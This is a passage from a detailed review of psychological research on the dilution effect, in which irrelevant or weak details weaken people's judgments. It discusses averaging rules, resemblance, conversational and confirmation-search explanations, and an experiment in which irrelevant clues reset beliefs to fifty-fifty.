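Adding and averaging differ most clearly when a new item is relevant and favourable but weak. Under an adding rule, any supporting evidence raises the judgment, while under an averaging rule, an item raises it only if the item's own value is higher than the current judgment. If the person who predicted 3.53 now learns something that points to a grade average of 3.4, with a weight of 0.5, the prediction falls to 3.51, even though the new item is evidence of an above-average student. Choosing different weights can change the size of this drop but not its direction, so weak favourable evidence provides a better test of the two rules than neutral details do.

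*The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* adapts an example from work on jurors by McKenzie, Lee and Chen. A witness is confident that she saw John Smith rob a bank. A second witness had a poor view and can say only that the robber was a man of Smith's height and race. People usually become less sure of Smith's guilt after hearing the second statement, even though it rules out many other suspects and so should make his guilt more likely.

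Lopes designed her milling-machine experiments, with 41 and 39 students, to test this. In some pairs, both samples were evidence of the same fault, but one was more lopsided, such as nine large parts out of ten followed by seven out of ten. In the second experiment, students who saw seven large parts first gave an average rating of 0.74, and those who saw nine first gave 0.91. They seem to have used the proportion of large parts as their rating.

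That proportion badly understates the evidence. Each large part is three times as likely to come from the machine that makes parts too large, and each small part is three times as likely to come from the other machine. Seven large parts and three small ones therefore give a likelihood ratio of 3⁴, or 81 to 1, in favor of the first machine. A student who has already seen nine large parts should become even more confident.

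Students moved their ratings in the correct direction 92% of the time when the stronger sample came second, but only 25% of the time when the weaker sample did. In the latter case, they usually lowered their confidence after seeing evidence that should have raised it. Results were similar in the first experiment, in which students judged whether a machine was working normally. Lopes divided most of those students into three groups by how they ranked the samples. Across the groups, 86% to 92% of moves were correct when the stronger sample came second, compared with 29% to 35% when the weaker sample did.

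These results are harder to explain away than many others on weak evidence. Readers may discount faint praise because somebody chose to offer it, as in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, but the students had no such reason to discount the evidence. Lopes told them that the two samples came independently from the same machine and questioned them afterwards to check that they had understood.

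Results with pictures are more mixed. Hotaling and colleagues showed nineteen students faces for two seconds each and asked which of two families each face belonged to. Each test face was a blend of the two family patriarchs' faces. The researchers set the blend separately for the top and bottom halves, so one half could resemble a patriarch strongly and the other only weakly. They showed some faces in the normal arrangement and others with the two halves moved apart sideways, to make viewers judge the halves separately.

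*The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* reports that people answered correctly 91% of the time for intact upright faces and 87% for split ones. When a split face had one strong half and one weak half, people did slightly worse than with the strong half alone, although both halves pointed to the same family. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data, so it deserves some caution. When the face was intact and both halves were weak, people added up the evidence and did better than with either half alone.

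Hotaling and colleagues conclude that averaging alone can't be right, because the mean of two equally weak halves is no stronger than one of them. This rules out a simple mean, but not Anderson's rule, which also averages in a starting impression. Suppose the starting value is a neutral 3.0 and each cue has a value of 3.4, all with a weight of 1. One cue gives 3.20 and two give 3.27, because the second cue reduces the influence of the starting value. Anderson's rule still doesn't explain why moving the halves apart should matter.

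Their own model does. In it, a viewer's attention moves back and forth between the halves of the face, collecting evidence until there is enough for a decision, and sometimes takes in the whole face at once. If the weak half points to the right answer 55% of the time and the strong half 75%, dividing attention equally between them gives 65%, which is worse than looking only at the strong half. A glance at the whole face combines the halves properly and gives more than 75%. Splitting the face prevents such glances, so the viewer is left with something close to an average. Reading a written report may be more like seeing a split face, since readers meet the facts one after another, but the experiment tested only faces.

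Weak support can also lower a judgment by narrowing what people think about. Lombrozo describes research in which people given no evidence rated an outcome's likelihood at 64.8 out of 100 on average, while people given weak evidence for it rated it lower. The researchers suggest that mentioning one minor factor, such as a newspaper's endorsement of a candidate, leads people to focus on it and overlook stronger reasons they would otherwise have considered. Someone who averages, by contrast, still has those reasons in mind.

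Two well-known lines of research apply the averaging idea to sales and advertising. In 2012, Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz described the presenter's paradox. People who put together an offer tend to add a minor extra to an attractive main item because they expect every benefit to raise the offer's value, but people who evaluate the offer may average its parts and value the whole less than the main item alone. Similarly, Sivanathan and Kakkar argued in 2017 that people judge a drug's side effects to be less severe overall when an advertisement lists minor ones alongside serious ones.

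Whether these responses are mistakes depends on the question. People asked to rate the severity of a drug's side effects may take this to mean how severe they *typically* are. An average is then the right answer, and adding mild effects to the list should lower it. Someone deciding whether to take the drug needs to know the total harm, which an extra risk of dry mouth cannot reduce. A cheap extra in an offer is more ambiguous, because a buyer could reasonably take it as a sign that the seller doubts the main product.

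Averaging may well explain why both weak and irrelevant items soften a judgment. But an irrelevant detail should leave the judgment unchanged, while weak support should strengthen it, so ignoring weak support is also a mistake, though a small one. The remedies differ for the same reason. A writer can delete the detail about the student's tennis without removing any evidence about his grades, but a manufacturer that deleted dry mouth from its list of side effects would be hiding one.

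## Finding meaning in details that have none

An averaging rule uses only a detail's value and weight, not what the detail is about. If details about tennis and houseplants are both neutral and carry the same weight, they should weaken a prediction equally. But Fein and Hilton found that useless facts weaken judgments much more when they seem to reveal something about a person than when they are trivial. Other explanations of dilution therefore start from the content of the details. Readers may compare the details with their idea of a type of person, wonder why anyone mentioned them, or search them for signs of something they hope to find.

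### Comparing a person with a picture

Kahneman and Tversky argued that people often judge how likely something is by resemblance, a shortcut they named the representativeness heuristic. To predict whether a student will get high grades, people consider how much he resembles their idea of a student who gets them. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley used this heuristic to explain dilution, and so did Zukier in his 1982 follow-up.

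Tetlock and Boettger describe the reasoning using a theory of similarity that Amos Tversky published in 1977. In this theory, features that two things share make them more similar, and features that only one of them has make them less similar:

similarity = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here A is the set of features in the description of the student, and B is the set in the reader's picture of a top student. A ∩ B contains the features they share, A − B those only in the description, and B − A those only in the picture. The function f measures how much a set of features counts, and θ, α and β are weights.

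Suppose a reader pictures a top student as someone who studies long hours, never misses a lecture, takes tidy notes and wears glasses. Let each feature count as 1, θ be 1, and α and β each be 0.1 (invented values). A description that mentions only the 31 hours shares one feature with the picture and lacks three, so the similarity is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Adding tennis lowers it to 0.6, and four such details in total lower it to 0.3. Adding glasses instead raises it to 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. Even if glasses are equally common at every grade level, and so have no bearing on grades, they make the student more similar to the picture.

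This explanation is incomplete, because tennis is no more part of most people's picture of a failing or average student than of a top one. Mentioning it should therefore make the student seem less similar to all three, leaving the top student as the closest match. Most of Tetlock and Boettger's raters denied that the irrelevant items suggested average grades, which counts against the possibility that people picture the average student as having ordinary hobbies. It seems more likely that a poor match makes people less sure, and that they express their doubt by moving towards the middle of the scale.

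Tetlock and Boettger's second task gives this idea some support. Participants read about David, a psychotherapy patient, and rated the likelihood that he abused children on an 11-point scale, where 6 meant no more or less likely than anyone else. Some learned that he had violent sexual fantasies and a serious drinking problem, and others that he wanted to adopt a second child and volunteered at a school. Among participants who answered anonymously, ratings averaged 2.35 points from the midpoint when they read only these facts, and 1.45 points when the description also mentioned that David had an IQ of 110, had hurt his back skiing and liked telling jokes.

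Participants who received irrelevant or contradictory details were also less confident, averaging 4.16 on a confidence scale, compared with 5.02 for those who received the diagnostic facts alone or with more facts pointing the same way. But contradictory details should lower confidence, and the comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of irrelevant ones.

Peters and Rothbart's experiments are more direct evidence, because the effect of a useless detail depended on how well it fitted the category.

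But resemblance is a questionable guide when people already know a student's category, as they did in the 1981 shock experiment. An engineering student who writes poetry is just as much an engineering student as one who builds radios. If engineers tolerate stronger electric shocks on average, people should predict the same tolerance for both students, unless untypical engineers really do tolerate less. Some readers may believe that they do. That assumption about engineers is doubtful, but it would make the poetry relevant.

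The same reliance on typicality appears in other judgments of probability. In *Typicality and reasoning fallacies*, Shafir, Smith and Osherson (1990) gave people a category and a description of someone, such as Linda, who is 31, bright and outspoken. Some rated how typical the person was of the category, and others rated the probability that the person belonged to it. Linda was rated more typical of feminist bank tellers than of bank tellers, and also more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

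In advertising research, *Celebrity co-branding partners as irrelevant brand information* (2013) compared the effects of relevant information from a celebrity, irrelevant information, and both together. Irrelevant information diluted people's belief in the brand's benefits and their intention to buy only when they thought the celebrity was a poor match for the brand. This fits the resemblance explanation, but people who dislike a brand may call any celebrity a poor match for it, so the experiments in which researchers varied the fit themselves are better evidence.

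*The Moral Dilution Effect* applies the explanation to moral character. If people judge whether a man is bad by comparing him with their picture of a bad person, a man who cheats pensioners and collects stamps should seem less bad than one who only cheats pensioners. The dilution may have been more robust for bad people than for good ones because people have a more definite picture of a bad person, so irrelevant details weaken the match more easily. Or people's initial judgments of the bad people may have been more extreme, which would leave more room for dilution.

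Averaging explains these results equally well, because it also predicts that morally neutral details will soften a judgment. Researchers could test the two explanations against each other by adding details that are morally neutral but typical of a villain, such as a scar or black leather gloves. Averaging predicts that these details would still make the judgment milder, while resemblance predicts that they would make it harsher.

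### Why anyone would mention the tennis

Readers may also treat a detail as meaningful because somebody chose to include it. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people in a conversation expect each other's remarks to be relevant. Suppose someone asks whether the new accountant is any good, and a colleague replies that the accountant is very cheerful. The listener will look for a connection and probably infer that the colleague doesn't think she is good at her job.

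If participants expect an experimenter to give them only relevant information, they will presumably assume that even a student's tennis playing matters somehow. Some of Tetlock and Boettger's participants who expected an interview afterwards tried hard to work out how such details could matter. One learned that the student had never dated anyone for more than two months, took this as a sign of emotional instability, and concluded that he was likely to do badly.

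The main support for this explanation is the product experiment in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, where dilution disappeared when participants had reason to doubt that all the information was relevant. Before a sales scenario, the researchers warned half of the participants that some of the information might not be relevant to their task (Madsen, Hahn and Vorms, 2017, *The dilution effect*).

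However, the warning may not only have suspended an assumption about conversation but also led people to inspect each item more carefully, which could reduce dilution whatever its cause. In the grade experiment, Tetlock and Boettger gave a milder warning, that participants might or might not find the information useful, and participants' predictions still showed dilution. Either the exact wording matters a great deal or doubting the relevance of the details is not enough to prevent dilution.

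Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed the product data and found little or no support for the conversational explanation. He found none in his own experiment with 224 participants, and a meta-analysis of the available studies gave a similar result. His earlier sorting experiments, with 259 people, also count against the explanation. People who had just separated relevant items from irrelevant ones could hardly still assume that everything was relevant, but dilution disappeared only when they removed the irrelevant items before judging.

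In the 2007 experiment, only participants with a high personal need for structure, meaning a strong preference for clear and orderly situations, showed dilution. Kemmelmeier takes this as support for an explanation based on how people perceive others. That would make sense if people who like clear categories are more troubled by someone who doesn't quite fit one. But dividing the 224 participants by experimental condition and then by personality leaves small groups, which often differ by chance. The finding also wouldn't explain why the grade task failed to replicate, because a sample of 796 surely included many people who like structure.

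Igou and Bless proposed the conversational explanation in 2005. Igou defended it in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect* (2007) and argued that Kemmelmeier's alternative had limitations of its own. In *Is Diagnostic Evidence on the Dilution Effect Weakened* (2007), Kemmelmeier rejected these objections but agreed that it was still unclear how people's motivation to think carefully affects dilution. Igou later co-wrote *The Moral Dilution Effect*, which bases its prediction on resemblance rather than conversation.

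### Irrelevant testimony in a murder case

Madsen and colleagues tried to make the details seem to come from witnesses rather than from the researcher. Participants read a shortened account of a real court case in Paris, in which a man named Siem was accused of an assault that led to another man's death. They rated how likely it was that Siem had committed the assault, both before and after reading further information. The diagnostic information was that Siem had repeatedly threatened the victim in a dispute about drugs. The irrelevant information was that he walked with long strides and liked brightly coloured clothes. Some participants read these facts as witness testimony, and others read them as additions to the police enquiry.

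The analysis covered 185 people. The threats alone raised the average rating by 9.3 points out of 100 without a witness and by 7.4 with one. When participants also read about the strides and the clothes, the rating rose by only 4.8 points without a witness and fell by 1.4 with one. Adding the irrelevant facts had a statistically reliable effect, but including a witness did not.

Madsen and colleagues take this as evidence that dilution has no conversational basis, but the experiment can't fully support that conclusion. Courts hear witnesses because somebody expects their evidence to matter. The participants also knew that the story was much shorter than the original, so they could reasonably wonder why it still mentioned the bright clothes.

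The two witnesses differed in credibility as well. A trusted social worker testified about the threats, and a drug addict with a serious personality disorder testified about the strides and clothes. A second experiment, with 100 people, kept these roles for half of the participants and swapped them for the rest. Participants estimated how convinced a juror would be. With the original roles, the average estimate rose from 57.4 to 71.6 after the testimony about the threats alone, but was only 63.8 with the irrelevant testimony included. With the roles swapped, the testimony about the threats lowered the estimate from 64.2 to 56.1, apparently because people distrusted the witness. Adding the social worker's irrelevant testimony brought it to 58.6, a change too small to be statistically reliable.

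Madsen and colleagues infer that irrelevant information from a reliable source does not dilute a judgment. But in the swapped version, the threats had not made anyone more convinced of Siem's guilt, so the social worker's testimony had no increase to dilute. A fairer test would keep the social worker as the source of the threats and have a second trustworthy witness describe the clothes.

The participants' comments suggest another influence. Of the 30 people who commented on the version with the original roles, 11 said that the irrelevant witness would make no difference to a jury, and 13 said that she would. One of the 13 thought the prosecution might lose credibility by calling a witness who had nothing substantive to say.

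### When a detail justifies a milder judgment

If a prosecutor with strong evidence would not bother with such a witness, the decision to call her is a reason to doubt the case. So dilution can sometimes be a reasonable inference about whoever chose the information. But merely assuming that a detail must be relevant does not justify moderating a judgment.

Suppose a reader thinks a student is 80% likely to be in the top half of his class and then learns that he plays tennis. She assumes tennis is related to class rank but doesn't know in which direction. Tennis could be twice as common in the top half as in the bottom half, or half as common, and she thinks these are equally likely. The two possibilities cancel out, so tennis has a likelihood ratio of 1 for her and her estimate should stay at 80%. She should lower it only if she has a reason to think that playing tennis is evidence against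 his being in the top half.

That reason must also work in reverse for a student who studies very little. Tetlock and Boettger found that predictions for the 31-hour and 3-hour students were about equally far above and below 3.0, and found no sign that the details affected one student's prediction more than the other's. If readers generally took cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality, and thought superficiality caused poor grades, the 3-hour student's predicted grades should have fallen further instead of moving up towards the average. A fixed interpretation of each detail therefore can't explain the whole pattern.

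Listeners can find meaning in an irrelevant detail by inferring why the speaker mentioned it. Someone who says that a student works 31 hours a week and then mentions that he plays tennis may want to correct the impression that he does nothing but study. Someone who mentions a student's honesty after saying that he works only 3 hours a week may be trying to soften a harsh description. In both cases, the listener may take the detail as a qualification of the first fact. If speakers usually mention such details for this purpose, listeners are right to moderate their predictions in ordinary conversation. They make a mistake when they do so in the experiment, because the researchers chose the details to be irrelevant.

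Irrelevant details can also give a reader reason to doubt the source. Suppose 40% of the top half of the class and 10% of the bottom half study 31 hours a week, so a trustworthy report of those hours makes the student 80% likely to be in the top half. But the source rambles so badly that the reader thinks there is a 50% chance the figure was made up. If a source making up a figure would say "31 hours" a quarter of the time about students in either half, the probability that the student is in the top half falls to 65%, even though the rambling details have no bearing on grades.

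Tetlock and Boettger expected dilution to disappear if the added facts were too absurd for anyone to connect with grades, such as a series of methane storms on Jupiter. But they also thought such facts would make participants question the credibility, and even the sanity, of whoever supplied them. Participants who lost trust in the source should also trust the reported study hours less, so absurd details might still weaken their predictions.

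These inferences work only if someone chose the details to inform the reader. If a university's form lists every student's hobbies, a mention of tennis is no evidence that tennis matters, and a reader who moderates her prediction because of it has made a mistake. The same is true if a computer picks the details at random and the reader knows this.

Some speakers use irrelevant details to mislead. A defence lawyer might mention his client's love of gardening so that the jury thinks less about the threats. This works if jurors take the gardening as a helpful qualification. If they recognise his purpose, they may conclude that he had nothing better to offer, but they have no reason to give the threats less weight.

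Madsen and colleagues quote a related argument by Kemmelmeier against the conversational explanation. Dilution also occurs in accounting audits, he argues, where the auditor has to allow for possible deception by the other party. This objection is fair if people assume relevance only when they trust the speaker. But if they assume it out of habit, they could keep doing so in an audit, where it no longer makes sense.

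### Looking for signs of a benefit

Someone who knows that a detail is irrelevant may still count it against a claim. Meyvis and Janiszewski attribute dilution in product judgments to the way buyers look for evidence. Suppose a buyer wants a toothpaste that whitens teeth, so she reads the packet for signs that it will. She counts the whitening agent as support, but she groups the flip-top cap with everything else that fails to confirm the benefit, including any evidence that the toothpaste does *not* whiten teeth. Once she has also read about the mint flavour and the recycled box, only one of the four facts supports whitening, whereas all of her evidence did when she knew only about the whitening agent.

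This explains why dilution persisted after participants acknowledged the information was irrelevant. They could agree that a cap has nothing to do with whitening and still be disappointed not to find another sign of it. The conversational explanation accounts less well for this result, since people who call a detail irrelevant have apparently stopped assuming that it matters.

Meyvis and Janiszewski also found that dilution depended on whether people processed the information with the desired benefit in mind. Someone who reads about the cap to find out whether the tube will leak in a suitcase isn't looking for evidence of whitening, so she doesn't notice that the cap provides none. Simple averaging doesn't predict this difference, because a neutral item has the same value in both cases. It would also need the assumption that the buyer's purpose changes the item's weight.

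If buyers treat irrelevant facts as failures to confirm, the effect should reverse when they are looking for faults. Simonson, Nowlis and Simonson (1993), in *The effect of irrelevant preference arguments on consumer choice*, found a pattern like this in two studies. They showed respondents someone else's reasons, on the pretext that a limited budget meant two people would use each questionnaire. People tended to be less likely to choose an option after seeing an irrelevant reason for preferring it, and could be more likely to choose it after seeing an irrelevant reason for rejecting it.

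*Positively useless* reports a similar effect for online reviews. An irrelevant review shown alongside positive ones could improve people's impressions of the product, but only if it had a negative label such as a one-star rating.

A person who opens a one-star review expects to learn what is wrong with the product. If the reviewer complains only that the courier was rude, the reader looks for a fault in the product, finds none, and may think better of it. The conversational explanation also accounts for this improvement, because a reader who assumes that reviewers report the worst problem they found could reasonably conclude that this product has no serious ones. Averaging doesn't predict the improvement, because a neutral or negative item can't raise an opinion that is already favourable.

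The search explanation is less convincing for judgments of people. A buyer looks for what she wants, but most participants have no reason to want a stranger to get low grades or be a bad person. If they always searched for signs of good grades, irrelevant details should lower their predictions for the lazy student too, which is the opposite of dilution. The explanation works only if people form a hypothesis from the first fact and then look for support. After learning that a student works 3 hours a week, they would have to search for more signs of failure and become less sure when they found none. People may well do this, but product experiments can't establish that they do.

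### Where the predictions differ

Most dilution experiments can't show which explanation is right, because all three often predict the same result. For example, learning that a student who studies 31 hours a week also plays tennis could lower the grade people predict because tennis is not part of the usual picture of a top student, because the reader may wonder why anyone mentioned it, or because it is not a sign of good grades. The predictions differ when the researcher changes the detail, the way it was chosen or the reader's purpose.

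The table below shows how each addition affects the predicted grade, assuming that glasses fit the reader's picture of a top student but are unrelated to grades, and that the reader knows when a computer has chosen a detail at random.

| Detail added to "studies 31 hours a week" | Resemblance | Conversation | Search for confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tutor mentions that he plays tennis | Lower | Lower, if it sounds like a qualification | Lower |
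| A computer picks "plays tennis" at random | Lower | No change | Lower |
| A computer picks "wears glasses" at random | Higher | No change | Lower |
| The reader learns about the tennis before knowing that the question concerns grades | Lower | Lower, if it later seems like a qualification | No change |

The random choice of glasses is the most useful case because each explanation predicts a different result. However, participants who think glasses are a sign of good grades would count them as confirmation, so researchers would have to check participants' own beliefs about glasses instead of relying on other people's ratings.

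The weak effect of trivial facts in Fein and Hilton's studies is already hard to reconcile with the search explanation. Buying a notebook and getting on with his parents equally fail to confirm that a man is health-conscious, so a reader who counts every failure should hold both against the idea. The resemblance explanation could account for the difference if buying a notebook is too trivial to affect how well a man fits a picture, so that f in Tversky's formula gives it a value near zero. The conversational explanation could account for it if readers look for a meaning in the notebook, find none and give up.

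## Irrelevant clues that return beliefs to fifty-fifty

Most explanations of dilution predict that an irrelevant detail will weaken a judgment somewhat. In the experiment by Albertazzi and colleagues, many people instead went straight back to 50% after an irrelevant clue, as if they had learned nothing before it.

In a laboratory at the University of Siena, 379 participants read a short introduction to a problem with two possible answers and used a slider to say how likely each answer was. They then received ten more pieces of information, one at a time, and answered again after each. The screen reminded them of everything they had seen so far, so a participant who went back to 50% had not simply forgotten the earlier evidence.

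### Three versions of one problem

One group of 128 participants read about a series of thefts in a small town. The culprit was either a quiet man who had once received treatment for kleptomania or an outgoing man with a minor record for petty theft. Some later clues incriminated one of the suspects, for example that he had gambling debts or had carried a heavy bag home on the night of a burglary. The irrelevant clues were not about either man, such as that the thief had taken a rare coin collection or that the mayor had offered a reward.

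Another 112 participants read the same story and the same kind of incriminating clues, but in place of each irrelevant clue they saw a message that there was no new information. The remaining 139 tried to work out which of two urns a series of coloured balls came from, with white balls as the irrelevant evidence.

In all three versions, each new piece of information had a 0.45 chance of pointing to the right answer, a 0.30 chance of pointing to the wrong one and a 0.25 chance of pointing to neither. The researchers told participants these chances.

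An incriminating clue is therefore 0.45/0.30 = 1.5 times as likely if the man it names is guilty as if he is innocent. Suppose a participant starts at 50% and sees two more clues against the quiet man than against the outgoing one. The odds that the quiet man is guilty are then 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, a probability of 2.25/3.25, or about 69%. Five clues against him and three against the other man give the same probability as two and none, because a clue against one man cancels a clue against the other. If she then learns about the mayor's reward, her answer should stay at 69%, since the chance of an irrelevant clue is 0.25 whoever is guilty.

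Each answer earned up to 100 points, worth one euro, according to this formula:

points = 100 × [1 − (v − r)²]

Here r is the participant's answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and v is 0 or 1 depending on which possibility is true. A participant earns the most on average by reporting what she believes, but she loses little by answering 0.5 instead. If the true probability is 69%, an answer of 0.69 earns 78.7 points on average and an answer of 0.5 earns 75, a difference of less than four cents.

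### How often people moved, and where they went

Albertazzi and colleagues compared each answer with the one Bayes' rule would give starting from the participant's previous answer. By this standard, any change after irrelevant information is an error.

| | Story with irrelevant clues | Same story with no-information messages | Urns |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often people changed their answer after irrelevant information | 76.3% | 61.7% | 63.6% |
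| Average change, in percentage points | 14.2 | 5.1 | 10.3 |
| Share of people best described as resetting | 36.7% | 8.9% | 21.6% |

People changed their answers 61.7% of the time even after reading that there was no new information. Much of this may be imprecision, because the slider showed no starting position and participants had to find their previous answer again. The average change is therefore more informative than how often answers changed. It differed reliably between every pair of conditions and was almost three times as large with irrelevant clues as with no-information messages.

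In the story with irrelevant clues, many answers moved to exactly 0.5, often from far away. Albertazzi and colleagues call a change from any other value to exactly 0.5 a belief reset. When there were between one and four more clues against one suspect than against the other, resets were 15 to 28 percentage points more common after irrelevant clues than after no-information messages, and all of these differences were statistically reliable. Resets were also 9 to 20 points more common with urns than with no-information messages, although the difference was not quite reliable when the evidence favored one answer by a single signal.

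The comparison between the story and the urns is less clear. Resets were 3 to 10 points more common in the story, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The story also produced larger changes and a larger share of people best described as resetting, and both differences were significant. So the experiment gives good evidence that irrelevant clues have more effect than an explicit statement that there is nothing to report, but only mixed evidence that a story makes people reset more than a white ball does.

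More evidence did not clearly narrow the gap between irrelevant clues and no-information messages, whereas dilution disappeared in the juror experiments with enough diagnostic evidence. But ten rounds rarely produced a very one-sided case, and only 28 of the 952 answers in this analysis came when one side was ahead by five or more.

### Whether a reset lasts

Someone who answers 0.5 may still remember that the evidence favors the quiet man and return to her earlier view in the next round. To test this, Albertazzi and colleagues looked at resets immediately before a diagnostic signal and compared the next answer with two predictions.

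Suppose a participant resets her answer from 69% to 50% and then sees another clue against the quiet man. Her answer should rise to 60% if she has really started again from 50%, but to 77% if she still holds her earlier view.

On average, participants answered as if they had started again from 50%. Their answers differed from the prediction based on their earlier belief by 18.9 points in the story and 15.6 with urns, in the direction of the prediction based on 50%. They differed from the prediction based on 50% by only 3.8 points in the story and 1.7 with urns, and neither of these differences was statistically reliable. There were too few resets after no-information messages to test.

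Albertazzi and colleagues caution that this does not prove that people reason from 50% after a reset. Both predictions assume that people respond correctly to the next signal, and participants generally responded too strongly. But the result does count against the idea that a reset has no effect on later answers.

### A minority who start again

An average can't show whether everyone resets occasionally or a few people reset often, so the researchers fitted four rules to each participant's answers. For each person they chose the rule that fit best after a penalty for having more adjustable parameters. Two of the rules allow people to respond too strongly or too weakly to diagnostic signals. They differ only after an irrelevant signal, when one leaves the belief unchanged and the other returns it to 0.5. The other two are cruder versions in which every diagnostic signal sends the answer to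 0 or 1.

The rule that combines ordinary updating with resets best described 36.7% of participants who saw irrelevant clues in the story, 8.9% of those who saw no-information messages and 21.6% of those who saw urns. The crude rule with resets best described another 10.2%, 2.7% and 10.8% of these groups, respectively. Resetting therefore isn't limited to people who just react to whatever they saw last.

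These percentages depend on how the researchers model errors in people's answers. In the July 2026 version of the paper, Albertazzi and colleagues used the same sample and a slightly different error model, and the shares for ordinary updating with resets were 45.3%, 10.7% and 30.9%. The order of the conditions and the rough size of the gaps didn't change, so they are more reliable than any single percentage.

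The fitted rules also show that a reset does not always increase a person's error. People in the story who reset tended to respond to an incriminating clue about as strongly as they should have responded to two. One clue would take such a person to about 70%, when the correct answer is 60%, so resetting to 50% would leave her no further from the correct answer. Three clues against the same man would take her to about 93%, when the correct answer is 77%, and a reset would increase her error from 16 points to 27. Resets therefore increase error most when people have accumulated a lot of evidence, even if they exaggerate it.

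### What the researchers planned in advance

The experiment was preregistered, but the resets were not part of the plan. The main analysis in the *Updated Pre-Analysis Plan* estimates how often people mistake an irrelevant signal for one that favors a particular answer. In July 2026, Albertazzi and colleagues reported an estimate of about 12% for irrelevant clues in the story and practically zero in the other two conditions. The 12% was very imprecise, and the later version of the paper leaves it out.

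That model also explains resets poorly. Under it, someone at 69% who mistakes an irrelevant clue for one against the other suspect would drop to 60%, not 50%. The researchers had expected irrelevant signals to strengthen existing beliefs, but the data did not support this. They developed the reset analysis and the classification of participants in response to patterns in the data. The patterns are strong enough that chance probably doesn't explain them all, but a new experiment that predicted resets in advance would be much better evidence.

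The paper and the study's public registration also differ on how participants were assigned to conditions. The paper reports random assignment to all three. In the registration, *Narrative Belief Updating*, Albertazzi (2025) describes random assignment only between the story with irrelevant clues and the urns, and lists the no-information version as a follow-up with a single condition. According to the registration's change log (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), the researchers added the follow-up after running the original experiment, to separate the effect of the clues from the effect of the story.

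If the registration is right, the people who saw no-information messages took part later than the others and may have differed from them. This matters because the clearest results come from comparing them with the people who saw irrelevant clues. Such a difference seems unlikely to explain a rise in the share of resetters from 8.9% to 36.7%, since all the volunteers took part at the same laboratory, but random assignment would have made this explanation much easier to dismiss.

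### Why exactly 0.5?

Averaging can't readily explain resets. The idea that people look for the speaker's reason for mentioning a detail doesn't fit well either, since the instructions said the clues were chosen at random. Albertazzi and colleagues consider three other causes.

One possible explanation is random error in people's answers. If a participant moves the slider too far in one round, her next answer will probably be less extreme even if she hasn't changed her mind. But that answer should move back toward her actual belief, which need not be 50%. Random error doesn't explain why so many answers land on exactly 50%, or why this happens so much more often after irrelevant clues than after no-information messages.

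Another possible explanation is that people are unsure what the right probability is. Enke and Graeber found in 2023 that people who are less certain of their own reasoning give answers closer to 50%. An extra clue may prompt a participant to reconsider the whole case and doubt her earlier conclusion, while a message that there is no news makes it easy to keep that conclusion. Uncertainty explains movement towards 50% better than it explains answers of exactly 50%.

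The third is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets whose odds are unclear. Suppose a participant thinks the probability could be anything from 40% to 80%, and judges each answer by its lowest average score across that range. An answer of 0.5 earns 75 points whoever is guilty. An answer of 0.6 earns 84 points if she is right and 64 if she is wrong, which averages 72 if the probability is 40%. The safest answer is therefore 0.5. If she thought the probability was between 60% and 80%, an answer of 0.6 would average at least 76 points, and she would have no reason to answer 0.5.

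Ambiguity aversion can explain the results only if irrelevant clues make people consider a wider range of probabilities. Some of the clues could plausibly do this. In one, a witness saw a suspicious van, and in another, an anonymous letter claimed responsibility for the burglaries. Either might make a participant wonder about a third culprit, although the instructions allowed only two.

The experiment can't distinguish doubt about the right probability from ambiguity aversion because participants reported only a single number each time. Someone who answers 0.5 may believe that the chances are even, may have no idea what they are, or may still favor one suspect but prefer a safe payment. The researchers didn't ask how sure participants were or what range of probabilities they thought possible. Paying more for correctly identifying one suspect than the other would help, because it could move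 the safe answer away from 0.5. If people still reset to 0.5 after the safe answer had moved, a preference for safe payments would not explain it.

A simpler possibility is that some people answer the wrong question. Asked how likely the quiet man is to be guilty, they may consider only the latest clue, see that it has no bearing on his guilt, and answer 50%. Kahneman and Tversky's participants seem to have done something similar when an uninformative sketch led them to ignore the number of engineers in the group. Some of the irrelevant clues may also encourage this answer because they describe a failure to find evidence, such as broken security cameras or a hidden camera that recorded nothing useful. A reader could easily take these to mean that nobody knows who did it. Comparing responses to each clue would show whether these clues cause more resets to 50% than the coin collection does.

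### How much longer a decision might take

Albertazzi and colleagues estimated the practical effect of resets by simulating readers who keep collecting signals until they are sure enough to decide. Each simulated reader starts at 50%, receives signals with the same probabilities as in the experiment, and uses Bayes' rule for the diagnostic ones. After an irrelevant signal, she either keeps her belief or resets to 50%. The chance of a reset comes from the experiment and depends on the condition and on how far her belief is from 50%.

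| Median number of signals needed to reach | 80% confidence | 90% confidence | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, no resets | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| Story with no-information messages | 14 | 28 | 42 |
| Urns | 17 | 36 | 61 |
| Story with irrelevant clues | 17 | 39 | 74 |

About a quarter of the clues counted are irrelevant. The delay grows with the confidence required because a reader who needs to be surer must go longer without losing her progress. Reaching 80% confidence takes four more clues against one suspect than against the other, and reaching 95% takes eight more.

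In a separate calculation, the researchers let the readers continue for a fixed number of signals and measured the squared error of their beliefs (the Brier score). Over the first 10 signals, resets after irrelevant clues added 0.006 to a Bayesian reader's average error. Over 100 signals, the resets added 0.088, compared with 0.008 for the no-information version.

All of these figures come from a simulation that extrapolates far beyond the data. No participant saw 74 signals or had to decide when to stop. Participants saw ten signals each, so hardly any can have had eight more clues against one suspect than against the other. Many who reported extreme beliefs had probably overestimated the strength of a smaller amount of evidence. The simulation assumes that a reader who reaches 90% on strong evidence is as likely to reset as a participant who reached it on much less. If strong evidence makes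 people less likely to reset, the real delay would be shorter.

Readers who exaggerate the evidence would also reach 95% sooner than in the simulation, with or without resets. Someone who counts each clue as two needs only four more clues against one man than against the other.

The simulation also doesn't allow for differences between people. It gives every reader in a condition the same chance of resetting at a given level of confidence, but the classification of participants suggests that some people reset often and others rarely or never. A reader who reset after every irrelevant clue would need about 560 signals on average to reach 95%, while one who never reset would have no delay. The median may therefore be a poor guide for an organization that relies on a single decision-maker.

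### Delay without a false statement

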